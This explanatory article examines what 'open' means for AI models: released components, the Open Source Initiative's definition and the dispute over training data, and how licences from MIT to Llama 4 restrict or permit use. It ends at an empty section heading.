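# What openness means for AI models and why the definition matters for safety oversight

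## What an AI model consists of and which parts developers release

The openness of an AI model is the degree to which people outside the organisation that built it can obtain, use and examine its parts. Developers apply the word "open", and often the older software term "open source", to releases whose contents differ widely. Two releases from November 2026 are near opposite ends of this range. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 2.8 trillion numbers that the model learned in training. In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026), the reporter Gu Yekai called it the largest open-source model in the world. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released Olmicro, a set of five small language models. Ai2 published the weights along with the training data, the training code,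 evaluation results and 1,707 versions of the models saved during training, according to its *Introducing Olmicro*. Kimi is much more capable than the Olmicro models, but people who download it know far less about how it was made.

Gu explains that "open source" in AI mainly means "open weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls "open-weight" the more accurate name for most of these models, since their developers publish the weights but not the training code and datasets. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer releases anything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation, under terms that do not restrict use. OpenUK's *AI Openness* notes that usage is slowly shifting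 from "open source" to "open weight", and that in 2026 the G7 governments are examining what AI openness means.

### From raw data to a released model

A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), the layers transform it, and the network outputs a prediction of the next token. Engineers design the architecture, which is the plan of layers and connections, but a training program sets the weights. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

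Suppose a university laboratory decides to build a language model with about three billion weights, close to the size of the largest Olmicro model. It first gathers raw data from web pages, books and program code. Most of this is unusable at first, so the laboratory writes programs that remove duplicates and junk, filter out harmful or private material, and set the proportions of each kind of text. It could then publish the raw collection, the cleaned dataset, the preparation code, or only a description of all three. The cleaned dataset contains what the model will learn from but not what the filters removed, and although the preparation code contains the filtering rules, nobody can rerun them without the raw collection. The laboratory may have reasonable grounds for withholding material. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions privacy and competitive advantage,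 and much web text belongs to people who never agreed to its republication.

Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The laboratory needs training code and settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights and the order of the data. Ai2 reports that its largest Olmicro model went through 5.07 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion more carefully chosen tokens, then another 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. This took about a week on 16 machines with eight specialised chips each. Leading commercial models need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. The laboratory can publish its code and settings or keep them private. It can also easily release only part of them, such as the code without the settings or the settings for one of the three stages.

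During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Many developers use them only to recover from a crash and delete them later. Ai2 kept one for every 1,000 training steps (every 5,000 in part of the last stage) and published them all, so that researchers can look for the point at which an ability appears, or restart training from the middle and change something. Researchers can't do either with only the final weights.

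Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The laboratory trains it on example conversations, then rewards outputs that human raters prefer, or answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The conversations, the ratings, the problems and the code that checks the answers form a second body of data that the laboratory can publish or withhold. The laboratory also has final weights from both pretraining and post-training, and may release either set or both.

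Post-training is easy to overlook when people argue about "the training data", but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply at this stage, after the initial training. For example, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its post-training, which included work to reduce its ability to write working exploits, the programs that attackers use to break into software. An outsider with a complete archive of the pretraining data would learn little about that change.

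Different organisations sometimes carry out different stages, which limits what each can disclose. Gu describes Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a language model for Southeast Asia that developers in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen. The developers could publish every document they added, but only Alibaba could disclose the 36 trillion tokens used in the model's pretraining.

To run the finished model, a user needs inference code, the program that loads the weights and passes text through them. It is much smaller than the training code, and developers cause confusion when they publish it and say they have released "the code". Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama releases include inference code but no training code. A commercial product also has input and output filters, web search and a chat window. These belong to the system around the model and are not normally included when someone downloads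 the weights.

The last components are evaluations and documentation. A developer can publish only its model's test scores, or also release the test questions and marking code so that others can repeat the test. Its documentation can range from a one-page summary on the download site to a long technical report. Ai2 calls the whole sequence the "model flow". Its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, presented the release of the full flow as a way to trace a model back to its training data.

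### Availability, permission and detail

Any of these parts can be open while another is closed. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* gives the unusual but possible example of a developer that publishes inference code but keeps the weights private. Listing the parts is not enough to determine how open a release is, because "open" combines three separate questions: whether outsiders can obtain a part, what they may legally do with it, and whether it contains enough information to be useful.

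A developer can call a model "open-weight" before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the company's new model as "open-weight" on 24 October. Two days later, Maier observed that users could reach the model only through Moonshot's own apps and programming interface, and that the company had promised the weights by 4 November. Until then, Maier wrote, "open-weight" described an intention, and nobody outside the company could check its benchmark figures. Moonshot did later release the weights. Such delays are common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category in its chart of leading models for weights that have been promised but not released.

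What people may legally do with a model depends on its licence. Anyone can download the Kimi files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a licence named after the model, so a company that wants to build on it has to read its specific terms. NVIDIA's page for one of its Nemotron 3.5 models lists OpenMDW 1.1, a standard licence for AI models. A licence can prohibit certain uses, but it can't stop someone who has the files from running them. Özcan and colleagues recall allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this, and they conclude that such terms are often hard to enforce.

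The level of detail is the hardest to judge from a press release. "We trained on publicly available web text" may be true but too vague for a skilled engineer to use. At the other extreme, a developer releases the full dataset and the code that produced it. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, falls in between. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company released the weights and training methods but did not disclose the training data. An account of the methods can help another developer train a similar model, but it doesn't show what data R1 was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe asked for in the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), the standard that the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024.

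Whether the detail is enough also depends on who is reading. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on a single eight-chip machine, so a university group could follow the published recipe from start to finish. Anyone could inspect an equally complete recipe for a model of Kimi's size, but very few could repeat the training.

A laboratory could do well on one measure of openness and badly on the others. It could publish everything, including the data, under a licence that permits only non-commercial research, or it could release the weights with no conditions but only one page of documentation. Supporters of the first release could call it more open because it includes more components, while supporters of the second could say the same because it has fewer restrictions on use.

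### The main kinds of release

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of openness in a table. The lowest is the fully closed model, which outsiders cannot use at all (Google's Flamingo). At the next three levels, customers can use the model through a particular application (Midjourney v7), through a programming interface, or API, that lets other software send requests (Claude 4), or through an API that also lets them fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples (GPT-5). People often call all four levels "closed". The three most open levels are open weights, then weights, data and code with use restrictions, and finally weights, data and code without restrictions.

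For most purposes four kinds are enough, with the three service levels taken together and the unreleased model left aside.

| Kind of release | What an outsider gets | A current model |
|---|---|---|
| Service access only | Answers from a model on the provider's servers, sometimes with fine-tuning there | Claude Fable (Anthropic) |
| Open weights | The weights and the means to run them, on one's own machines | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
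| Open weights with data and code, under restrictions | The weights, training data and training code, with limits on use | Nemotron 3.5 (NVIDIA) is the nearest, with the reservations below |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, training code and documentation, free of use restrictions | Olmicro (Ai2) |

The third row is hard to fill. Bengio and colleagues use BLOOM, which the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022 under a licence that forbids a list of uses. Among current models, NVIDIA's Nemotron family goes beyond open weights. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) describes it as an offer of models, datasets and recipes. It is kept out of the bottom row mainly because the released data may be incomplete, and less because of its licence. A developer can publish very large datasets without publishing everything the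 model learned from, and an announcement that mentions only "datasets" doesn't make clear which it has done.

The bottom row has always included at least one model. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed GPT-NeoX there, from the research group EleutherAI. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. But most people who talk about open AI catching up with the leading closed models have other models in mind.

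A single ladder mixes availability with permission. The step up from open weights adds parts, while the last step only removes licence conditions. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 therefore share a row in Bengio and colleagues' table, although Meta attaches restrictive terms to Llama and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short software licence that allows almost anything. The ladder also doesn't measure how detailed the released material is. It is a reasonable first sorting, but anyone who needs to rely on a particular model will have to check its files and licence.

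### Why the label matters

In software, "open source" implies that outsiders can read the code and find its faults. Özcan and colleagues argue that for advanced AI the term often overstates how much outsiders can see. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James similarly argues that weights give some insight into why a model produced an answer, but that nobody can fully inspect the model without the code and either the data or good information about it. Developers may also release a model without evaluating it thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models against four evaluation practices they had defined; one family met all four, and most met none. The label also has legal effects. The EU's AI Act exempts providers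 of some open-source models from certain duties. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring government approval before developers share frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technologies. Under rules of that kind, the definition of open source would determine which developers have to seek permission first.

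## Whether open source AI requires the training data

The term "open source" comes from software, where its meaning is fairly settled. Users may use an open-source program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without their changes. These four freedoms come from the definition of free software written by the Free Software Foundation (FSF), an American non-profit. In the text reproduced by the news site FOSS Force, the FSF treats access to the source code as a precondition for studying or changing a program.

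The precondition matters because a program exists in two forms. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which a computer can run but almost nobody can read. If a company releases only the machine instructions, people can use the program but do little else with it. The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's standard for software, therefore requires the source code in the "preferred form" for modifying the program, so a developer can't comply by publishing something technically readable that no programmer would want to work on. The GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, defines source code in much the same way, according to an article from All Things Open.

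The preferred form of an AI model is much less obvious. Like machine instructions, weights can't be read by people, but engineers routinely change a model by adjusting its weights directly. The training data shaped the weights, but most of the people who wrote it had no model in mind. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), says that nobody had a clear answer when the OSI took up the question.

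### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). The definition carries over the four freedoms almost unchanged and makes them depend on access to the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system. That form has three compulsory elements.

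Developers must release the parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that the OSI approves. Checkpoints and the final state of the training program are listed only as things a release "might include", so a developer that deleted its checkpoints can still comply.

The code for training and running the system must be complete and carry an OSI-approved software licence. It must fully specify how the developer processed and filtered the data and trained the system, including the settings.

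The definition requires "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must provide a complete description of all the training data, including any it cannot share, covering where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

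These conditions apply even if a developer claims the label for only part of its system. "Open source weights" must come with the corresponding code and data information. A model released with only its weights therefore doesn't meet the OSAID, even if its licence has no restrictions.

In its FAQ the OSI sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows, and attaches a duty to each:

| Class of data | What it covers | What the developer must do |
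|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it stays available, such as web pages | Say in full where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly by paying, such as a licensed newspaper archive | Say in full where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for reasons it can explain, such as patient records | Describe it in detail |

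The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* is stricter about training data than the definition it explains. It includes in the preferred form all training data that the developer may legally share, while the definition requires only a description of all the data and lists of what is public or available from third parties. Suppose a company writes a million math practice problems, trains a model on them, and wants to keep them from competitors. The company owns the problems and may legally share them, so under the clarification it has to publish them. Under the definition, a good description might be enough, because the problems are neither public nor available from third parties.

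Later summaries differ on when a developer may withhold the training data. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group for organisations that manage open-source software, require the dataset itself "when allowed". The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) accepts detailed information instead only when the data can't be distributed. But in September 2026, the Open Source Initiative's Katie Steen-James described open source AI as coming with either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. She attached no condition to that choice, so a company could withhold data it was able to share.

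### How the OSI drafted and tested it

The OSI gathered more than 100 participants from 27 countries, with funding from the Sloan Foundation and others. Volunteer groups examined existing AI systems and considered which components people need to exercise the four freedoms. They rated training code and data-processing code as more important for modifying a system than the training data. The OSI cites this result and the legal obstacles to sharing data as its reasons for not requiring datasets.

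An early version, draft 0.0.8, listed the original dataset as optional, which set off an angry debate. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defended the draft in *Explaining the concept of Data information* and rejected three alternatives. Some participants wanted developers to replace unshareable data with synthetic data, which the OSI thought expensive and untested at scale. Others wanted every component of an open source system to be open. The OSI replied that the free-software movement had also made compromises, such as exceptions for system libraries, to get more open tools into use. A third group regarded datasets built by crawling the web as theft and wanted them excluded. The OSI answered that there was no general agreement on this and that large data companies were already trading the same material.

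The Open Source Initiative's draft definition required that a skilled person be able to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data", but version 1.0 drops those words. The phrase made it explicit that a substitute dataset would do, which matters when the original disappears. Some readers still assume the phrase is there. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, praising the new definition in the wording of the old draft.

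The volunteers also tested the definition on existing models. Five passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. The OSI thought that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible terms, or both.

Falcon's place in that list is inconsistent with the OSI's earlier assessment. During the 0.0.8 stage, the OSI grouped it with Llama and Grok as a model that would fail under any licence because its developer did not share data information. In the FAQ, its licence is the only obstacle. The OSI may have looked at a different version or found more documentation, but neither post explains the change. The change suggests that "sufficiently detailed" was hard to apply even for the people who wrote it.

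The OSI calls these results part of a learning process and does not certify models. It reviews only licences and other legal documents, as it does for software, and in practice developers assess their own models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually careful self-assessment of Soofi S, a model that a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. The paper states that Soofi S satisfies the OSAID although the developers withhold one source, a commercial archive of 916 German newspapers and trade journals that made up 1.3% of the data in the first phase of training. It adds that the model would fail a stricter proposed European definition, which requires that others be free to redistribute every training token.

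### The argument for doing without the data

The OSI argues roughly as follows. Source is whatever form of a work people prefer to use when they modify it. People who modify trained models mostly fine-tune the weights and rarely need the original data. Much of that data can't lawfully be shared. A detailed description of the data, together with the code and whatever data can be shared, therefore gives outsiders what they need. Critics have disputed each of these steps, and some are stronger than others.

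In software, people use the same source code to study a program and to change it, so a rule that protects the freedom to modify also protects the freedom to study. This is not true of AI models. The OSI accepts in its FAQ that training data is important for studying a model, and denies only that people necessarily use it to modify one. But the OSAID also includes the freedom to study. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that researchers who lack the training data and the post-training methods cannot verify safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does.

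The OSI replies that a detailed description lets people study a system's biases even when they can't see the data. This is partly true, but a description records what the developer believes is in the data. Soofi S's training data, for example, included a small dataset meant to hold reworded questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, which are legitimate to train on. Soon after the release, outsiders examined the published dataset and found reworded questions from GPQA, a test the developers were using to evaluate the model. Droste and colleagues confirmed the mistake and removed GPQA from their overall scores. Someone with only the description would have had no reason to suspect a problem. I think this is the most damaging objection to the OSI's position, because it applies to an honest and careful developer.

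Fine-tuning, the usual way to modify a model, can change its tone, teach it a specialist vocabulary or train it to refuse certain requests. But it can't produce the model that would have existed if the developer had left something out of the training data. Suppose a model learned bad medical advice from a web forum. A user can fine-tune it to give better answers, but to build a version never trained on the forum, someone has to remove those pages from the data and train again. A post on the OSI's forum, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, calls it sleight of hand to treat information that enables some modifications as if it enabled all of them.

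The fact that people commonly adapt models without the training data is also weak evidence that open source AI doesn't require it. Most of them have never had access to the data, so they have learned to work without it. Similarly, programmers who have only a program's machine instructions sometimes patch them, but that doesn't make those instructions source code.

The OSI requires the training code because it wants outsiders to be able to rebuild a system from scratch, not just fine-tune it. In its FAQ, it imagines them removing the non-public data and training a new model on the rest. This is a real freedom that weights alone don't provide. The new model will differ from the original, though, especially if the original depended heavily on the missing data.

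The OSI has a stronger argument when it says that the law prevents developers from sharing some training data. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, was taken down after an allegation of copyright infringement, although it appeared to be legal to share in Japan. EU law lets developers train on much copyrighted text but does not let them redistribute it. Patients may agree to the use of their records for research without agreeing to publication. Federated learning trains a model on data spread over many machines, so there is no central dataset to release. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, which draws on eight interviews with people from European projects, finds that copyright shapes and often hinders their work.

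A participant in the OSI forum thread *Training data access* adds that a data requirement would prevent open-source developers from using copyright exceptions that otherwise suit them well. Closed developers could keep using the same text in private. The OSI similarly says that developers have an incentive not to publish their sources, because publishing them makes a developer easier to sue.

Critics can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because a hospital's model is still missing its training data even if the hospital can't publish its records. The OSI answers that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data. One critic, in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, objects that this argument starts from the wish for an influential definition and works backwards.

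The niche of models with open training data has grown since 2024. Droste and colleagues estimate that outsiders could reconstruct about 99% of the Soofi S data, and Ai2 publishes the data for its models. But published data isn't always legally safe to share. The OSI noted that Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo models, seemed to have the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, and that Ai2 simply hadn't been sued.

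The OSAID doesn't say how to measure whether a model rebuilt from a description of its training data is "substantially equivalent" to the original. Two models could have the same average test score but differ in which languages they handle well, what they refuse and what they have memorised. The OSI stresses that models develop behaviour unpredictably and that even their creators struggle to repeat a training run. This is a good reason not to demand an identical copy, but it also makes it hard to know whether a rebuilt model differs because the description was poor or because training runs vary.

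In its FAQ, the OSI compares its data information requirement to the Open Source Definition, which makes it possible to rebuild a program exactly but doesn't require it. The comparison only partly holds, because anyone who compiles complete source code gets a working program, even if the file differs slightly from the original. Someone who has data information but no data has to find substitute data before they can start training.

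Vague standards can still be useful. Courts apply legal terms such as "skilled person" by hearing evidence about particular cases, but the OSAID has no such procedure because the OSI won't review individual systems. In the forum thread *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a critic warns that the "obtainable" and "private" classes leave a lot of room for compliance in bad faith. A defender who had spent five months presenting the definition to lawmakers replies that one or two large companies would have defined open source AI instead if the OSI had waited a decade.

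### Three organisations that want more

Despite their dispute, the FSF partly agrees with the OSI. Its slides for the February 2025 FOSDEM free-software conference state that the non-software parts of a machine-learning application have no equivalent of source code. But the FSF concludes that training data should be free, and that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch as well as train it further.

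The Free Software Foundation (FSF) accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold training data such as medical records (quoted in FOSS Force, 2025). It would still call the application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did something vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. The software parts would have to be free, and users would need a reasonable way to retrain the system. In the forum thread about the FSF's announcement, a supporter of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) took this as a sign that the two organisations were close. They do agree on what a hospital should do, but they disagree about what to call the resulting system.

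The FSF has not relaxed its position since. According to the technology news site Slashdot, an FSF post from April 2026 says that to control their computing, users need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, another American non-profit, objected within days of the OSAID's release. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, complains that the definition does not require enough disclosure for the public to reproduce the scientific process of building a system. Kühn blames this on the OSI's decision not to publish a definition that "no existing AI system could currently meet". The OSI's concern seems exaggerated given its own evidence, because Pythia and OLMo were both released with their datasets. At least one system could have met a stricter definition in 2024, although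 Pythia's dataset, the Pile, had already been taken down and there were legal doubts about OLMo's dataset too.

Kühn's other complaint is about timing. Kühn doesn't claim to know that freely licensed training data is the only acceptable answer, and expects the best minds to need at least a decade to find an acceptable answer. The OSI wrote its software definition after many years of public discussion, and Kühn wanted it to call the OSAID "recommendations" until the field had comparable experience. Kühn predicted that companies would otherwise come to rely on version 1.0, making it almost impossible for the OSI to tighten.

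*The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that at least 20 organisations had endorsed the definition, including Mozilla, the Linux company SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation, but that discontent was growing.

Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, had to consider the question as a practical matter. Everything in the "main" section of its archive must meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines, on which the OSI based its original software definition. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed a formal vote. Under Proposal A in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model released under a free licence but without its original training data or training program would not meet the guidelines and could not go into main. The proposal did not cover the separate "non-free" section. According to its appendix on Debian's website, some of the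 models it would exclude might satisfy the OSAID.

Eight developers seconded the proposal. Russ Allbery argued that a model trained on nonfree data is nonfree by definition. Clint Adams answered, in the exchange *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), that Debian's main archive already seemed to contain plenty of such models. These were small trained components that had come in with ordinary software, not chatbots. A strict rule could therefore have forced Debian to remove software its users already had. In the same discussion, Stefano Zacchiroli considered non-open data "less nasty" than nonfree code, and another developer pointed out that many other free-software distributions apply such rules only to code.

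On 8 May Zhou withdrew the proposal, explaining that the community was underprepared, that people with other views had had too little time, and that a vote without real alternatives would be less convincing (quoted in *withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025). Hartman withdrew a competing option the same day to make an accidental vote less likely (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025). Debian never voted on the resolution, and its index lists it as withdrawn. In August 2026 Debian voted on a different matter, whether contributors may use AI tools in their work. Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that they may, if they take responsibility for the result.

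### The definition since 2024

In 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), defended the Open Source AI Definition as a threshold that a system either meets or does not. He was responding to people who prefer to describe openness as a spectrum. The OSI also promised to keep developing the definition as technology and practice changed, and asked for examples from fields such as biotechnology and computer vision.

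Steen-James's statement of September 2026 was mainly a response to the popularity of open-weight models. To show what weights alone don't allow, Steen-James cited research on Olmo in which scientists inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model learn and forget them. The example doesn't fit the OSAID well, because the researchers used the full training dataset, which the OSAID doesn't always require.

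The OSI has not revised the definition. In November 2026 it held the first of a series of discussions about the definition's future, announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) as "shaping the OSAID, together". Its website still listed version 1.0 when it published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December. Kühn predicted this lack of change, but two years is too short to show that change has become impossible.

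### A hospital model and a vanished website

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 300,000 patient records to predict which patients will need to return within a month. It releases the weights, all its code and a long description of the records, but not the records themselves. The description explains which wards the records came from, what each field means, how staff labelled the outcomes and which patients the hospital excluded.

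The OSI had this kind of case in mind, and the model meets its definition. A second hospital can arrange its own records in the same format and run the code to get a model fitted to its own patients, which it could not do with the weights alone. That model may serve it better than the original would.

Suppose the second model does badly on patients over 80. The second hospital's older patients may be different, or the description may have left out a step. The original may have the same weakness, and the first hospital's tests may have missed it. The staff can test the original on their own patients, but they can't check the first hospital's records to find the cause. They are better equipped to build their own model than to investigate someone else's. The FSF would call the original nonfree but might excuse its use. Under Proposal A, Debian would have kept it out of main.

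Training data from the web raises a different problem. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2024 on a billion public web pages and published its code and a list of every page's address. By the end of 2026, a quarter of the pages have changed or disappeared. The developer has a copy of the original pages but no right to publish it.

The OSI warns in its FAQ that public data can degrade as links die, and hopes that communities will develop standards and tools to deal with this. Until they do, the data information has to serve as a fallback. While defending draft 0.0.8, the OSI also asked whether a model would stop being open source if its dataset became unavailable, and answered that a skilled person could replace the missing data with similar data. The final definition no longer mentions similar data. It also doesn't specify whether a model has to meet the standard only on the day of release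 or for as long as it carries the label, and it doesn't require the developer to preserve anything.

The lost pages probably matter little to someone who wants a model of about the same general ability, since few of them made much difference individually. But they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model trained on a particular novel or on the answers to a particular test, because the list shows only that the developer collected a page from a certain address, not what was on the page that day.

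Requiring the data would not fully solve this, because published datasets disappear too. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, an open dataset that had already been taken down when the OSI's volunteers passed the model. If the rule required the data to stay available, Pythia would have stopped being open source when the Pile was taken down, although the model had not changed. The OSAID lets Pythia keep the label, but researchers who want to read its training data have to find a surviving copy and work out whether their own country allows them to use it.

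## Whether a licence that restricts use can be open

A developer can publish all its training data and still use a licence to limit what people do with the model, but the Open Source Initiative's standards disqualify the model as open source if it does. The OSI's software definition, as listed by Mozilla, rules out discrimination against persons or groups and against "fields of endeavor", and the OSAID includes the freedom to use a system for any purpose. Many people who work on AI safety nevertheless want licences to ban dangerous uses, because a developer that has published its weights can't stop a misuser by closing an account. The value of these bans depends on whether they work, which depends partly on copyright.

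### Whether copyright covers weights

Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. A licence is the owner's permission, usually with conditions, and someone who copies the work while breaking a condition can be liable for infringement. A US appeals court applied this reasoning to an open-source software licence in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). If a work has no copyright, people can copy it without permission, so the owner can't use copyright law to enforce a licence's conditions.

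Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and Henderson and Lemley think weights are likely to count as purely functional. The best counterargument is that courts protect machine code, although programmers rarely write it directly. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler produces machine code from code a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original.

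Copyright may well protect the inference code, but this helps developers little, because users can run the same weights with other software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also considers protection for weights unlikely, and notes that there is no settled precedent. The answer may differ in the EU, where a separate right protects investment in a database even if the contents aren't original. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right can cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model.

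This uncertainty matters much more for restrictive licences than for permissive ones. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a permissive licence just grants a permission people didn't need. A developer with a restrictive licence would have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

### The terms compared

The table compares five licences: two permissive software licences, a licence the Linux Foundation wrote for models, a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), and Meta's licence for Llama 4. The RAIL came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

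| Licence | Excluded users | Forbidden uses | Conditions for sharing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | None | Keep the licence text and notices |
| Apache 2.0 | None | None | Keep the licence text and notices, and state any changes |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | None | None | Keep the licence text and notices |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | None | A list that includes giving medical advice | Impose the same restrictions on the next user |
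| Llama 4 Community License | Companies with over 700 million monthly users; for multimodal models, people and companies based in the EU | A long list in a separate policy | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama", and begin the names of derived models with "Llama" |

The 700-million-user threshold in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is measured in the calendar month before the model's release. A company that passes it later keeps its rights, but one that had already passed it must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason. In practice the clause excludes a few very large companies. Fortune (2023) described the same threshold in the Llama 2 licence as a move to lock out rivals.

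Meta's agreement incorporates its acceptable-use policy, so someone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Meta may then terminate the licence, and the user must delete the model. The European exclusion is easy to miss because it appears in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and not in the agreement itself. It covers multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta's page for one of them, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, adds an exception for end users. But a researcher living in Paris who wants to download and test that model has no licence to do so, even if the research is harmless.

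Meta has loosened some of its licence terms. Llama 2's licence banned people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta dropped this ban in Llama 3.1 and instead required those models to include "Llama" in their names.

The Linux Foundation released the first version of OpenMDW in 2025. According to *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, its drafters worked with Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Meta, and objected to software licences that don't fit models and to community licences that exclude users or uses. Dolan (2026), a lawyer at the Linux Foundation, submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026 in *For Approval*. He explains that a model release can involve copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets at once. OpenMDW gives permission under all of them for everything the developer provides, and places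 no limits on the model's outputs. It doesn't specify what the developer must provide, so a company that applies it to weights alone still falls short of the OSAID.

OpenMDW also contains one condition that the MIT licence lacks. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the licence, unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause, but only for patents. Including copyright matters because many authors believe developers trained models on their books without permission. A novelist could still sue over this, but would lose the right to use the model under OpenMDW. In the OSI's review thread, *For Approval*, a defender of the clause replied that it affects only someone who attacks a model as unlawful and wants to keep exploiting it. Llama 4's licence has a broader version, which covers claims about outputs and any intellectual property.

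### What developers use in 2026

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of them, with Apache 2.0 on 223 models and MIT on 63. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions, such as Llama's, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate list of prohibited uses. Small and older models tend to be downloaded more, so these figures describe the licences of widely used models better than those of the most capable ones.

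Recent large models have no standard licence. By August, NVIDIA had put 19 models under OpenMDW 1.1, including Nemotron models, and the American developers Arcee AI and Poolside had also adopted it. The licence is still uncommon. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), the project's own census, found 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT, although Chae and colleagues describe its main models as carrying a company agreement that restricts use.

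Moonshot's licences are in between. The licence for Kimi K2 begins with the ordinary MIT permission, and ScanCode LicenseDB, which reproduces it as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, classes it as permissive. The modified MIT licence for the later Kimi K2.5 required companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model prominently in commercial products. This clause doesn't ban any use, but it gives small and large companies different rights.

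### The case for bans and the case against

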